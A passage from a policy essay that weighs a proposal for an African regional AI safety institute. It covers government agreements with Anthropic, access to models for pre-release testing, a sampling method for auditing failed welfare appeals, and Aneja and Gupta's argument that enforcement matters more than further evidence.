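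AI companies have signed agreements with African governments. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes a three-year memorandum on education, health and public services. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya and Anthropic signed a declaration in September 2026 to cooperate on responsible AI, research and applications. These agreements may make it easier for African researchers to ask for access, but a training programme or research partnership does not give them the right to test a model before release. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* asks whether anyone outside Rwanda and the company has a say in the terms. Governments could give a regional institute that say by writing it into such agreements.

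After the US executive order of June 2026 and the government's hold on Fable 5, American companies may no longer be able to decide alone who gets access to their models. Even if an African institute has a signed agreement to test a model, the US government could delay the model, or the institute might receive it too late to influence the release.

African countries also have less of a formal relationship with the United States to rely on. By June 2026, the United States had signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). These non-binding agreements are meant to align standards, speed up joint research and expand American AI exports. Kenya belongs to the safety network but has no such deal, and even a deal would not guarantee its testers access because it would be non-binding.

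But much of the evidence Orembo wants does not require early access. Nigatu and colleagues found dangerous Tigrinya translations in a service that anyone can use, and the safety institutes ran their Swahili test on open-weight models. An African institute could test a chatbot in Hausa or Amharic on the day it is released and publish the results soon afterwards. Early access is still valuable because the developer can fix a fault before anyone is hurt. It matters more for dangerous abilities, such as help with a pathogen, which testers may need to examine with the safeguards switched off.

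Researchers studying credit, insurance and welfare systems need access to the organisations that use them, which is hard to get. An agreement with an American AI company would not have helped the reporters who asked for the weights in Kenya's insurance formula.

### Whether countries "deny themselves access"

Orembo writes that countries outside the network of safety institutes "deny themselves access" to shaping the agenda, but she doesn't name a country that could have joined and chose not to, which she would need to support the claim. China and India, which have far larger AI industries than any African country, are also missing from NIST's list of members. They may have chosen not to join, the members may have preferred to leave them out, or both.

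Kenya's membership gives Orembo some support. It joined without a safety institute, so having one was not a strict condition of entry, and a government with a few qualified people might have a case for joining. But Kenya's admission at the launch does not show that the network would accept 20 more African members now. Thigo's remark about talent suggests that the governments that never asked to join may have had nobody to send, which would make them less to blame. The AU could try to solve both problems by seeking a single seat for the continent, like the European Union's. Orembo does not suggest this, though it would fit her proposal well.

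### How an institute could find a failed appeal

An institute that only sends questions to models would not detect failed welfare appeals like those in South Africa, where the rules were at fault. Orembo says Kenya needs the capacity to evaluate "imported frontier systems", but an institute designed for that would miss the kind of harm in three of her four examples.

Suppose investigators pick 400 of an agency's refused applicants at random and check by hand whether each one qualified. They find that the agency wrongly refused 40, and that appeals later corrected two of those mistakes, or 5 per cent. With so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, but that is precise enough to tell this country from one where appeals correct 80 per cent of the errors. The study would need interviewers, a statistician and a lawyer, but not a powerful computer.

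The investigators would also need the agency's list of refused applicants. Civil society groups could find some of these people without the agency's help, but those who seek out an advice centre are probably better informed or more determined than the rest, so a study of them could overstate how well appeals work. Estimating how common a problem is requires a random sample, although a register of complaints can be enough to show that the problem exists.

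Legal power would therefore matter more to this part of the institute's work than access to frontier models. The institute could get some of that power by working with national bodies that already have it, such as ombudsmen, data protection authorities and human rights commissions. For example, an ombudsman could demand the records for the institute to analyse. The Observatory recommends partnering with the network of African national human rights institutions for a related purpose, to turn international norms into oversight in each country.

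### Aneja and Gupta's diagnosis

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, doubt that missing evidence is the main problem. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), published three weeks after Orembo's essay, they write that before the Dialogue began, researchers, civil society and affected communities had thoroughly documented many, if not all, of the harms discussed in Geneva. They find action lacking. The UN can bring people together, but it has no authority to make companies or governments act, and in their view neither the Dialogue nor the Panel clearly identified who was responsible for the harms.

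They also question the assumption that poorer countries mainly need more AI. In their view, the Dialogue treated lack of access as a deficit and paid too little attention to who profits from AI and whether it works in development projects. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that are already well documented. For those harms, they want it to set firmer expectations of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

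The insurance and grant cases strongly support them. A regional institute could only have given Kenya's government a second warning, and the South African claimants still had no remedy despite their evidence and court victory.

AI harms in Africa have not been thoroughly documented, and regulators can't act on harms that no one has recorded. No one has counted wrongful loan refusals, and few African languages have had a medical translation test like the one in Tigrinya. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, told the February panel that AI incident databases capture African cases poorly, and that a search for "Africa" in one returned material about African Americans. She gave the example of automated grading that had caused problems for students at African universities.

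The two positions overlap. Aneja and Gupta also want regional hubs, with a continuing mandate and resources, that gather evidence near where people use AI. Their organisation and the Global Center both belong to the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations that began work in February 2026 and studies AI harms with the communities affected. They differ mainly on what to do first. Orembo's answer is better for credit scoring and neglected languages, because nobody knows how large the harm is. For Kenya's insurance formula and South Africa's grant, more measurement would delay a remedy that the existing evidence justifies.

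Orembo can also fairly reply that enforcement needs evidence, because without figures like those in the South African case, a government can dismiss each wrongful refusal as an isolated mistake. But her essay does not explain what would happen if a government ignored her institute's findings.

Public purchasing is one partial solution, recommended by Thigo and by Aneja and Gupta. Without needing a new law, a ministry could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier let independent testers examine it first. The contract could also require a working appeals process and regular figures on how many appeals succeed. This would work best against a foreign supplier whose product fails in a local language, and would help much less where the ministry itself wants the harmful rule, as in the South African grant case.
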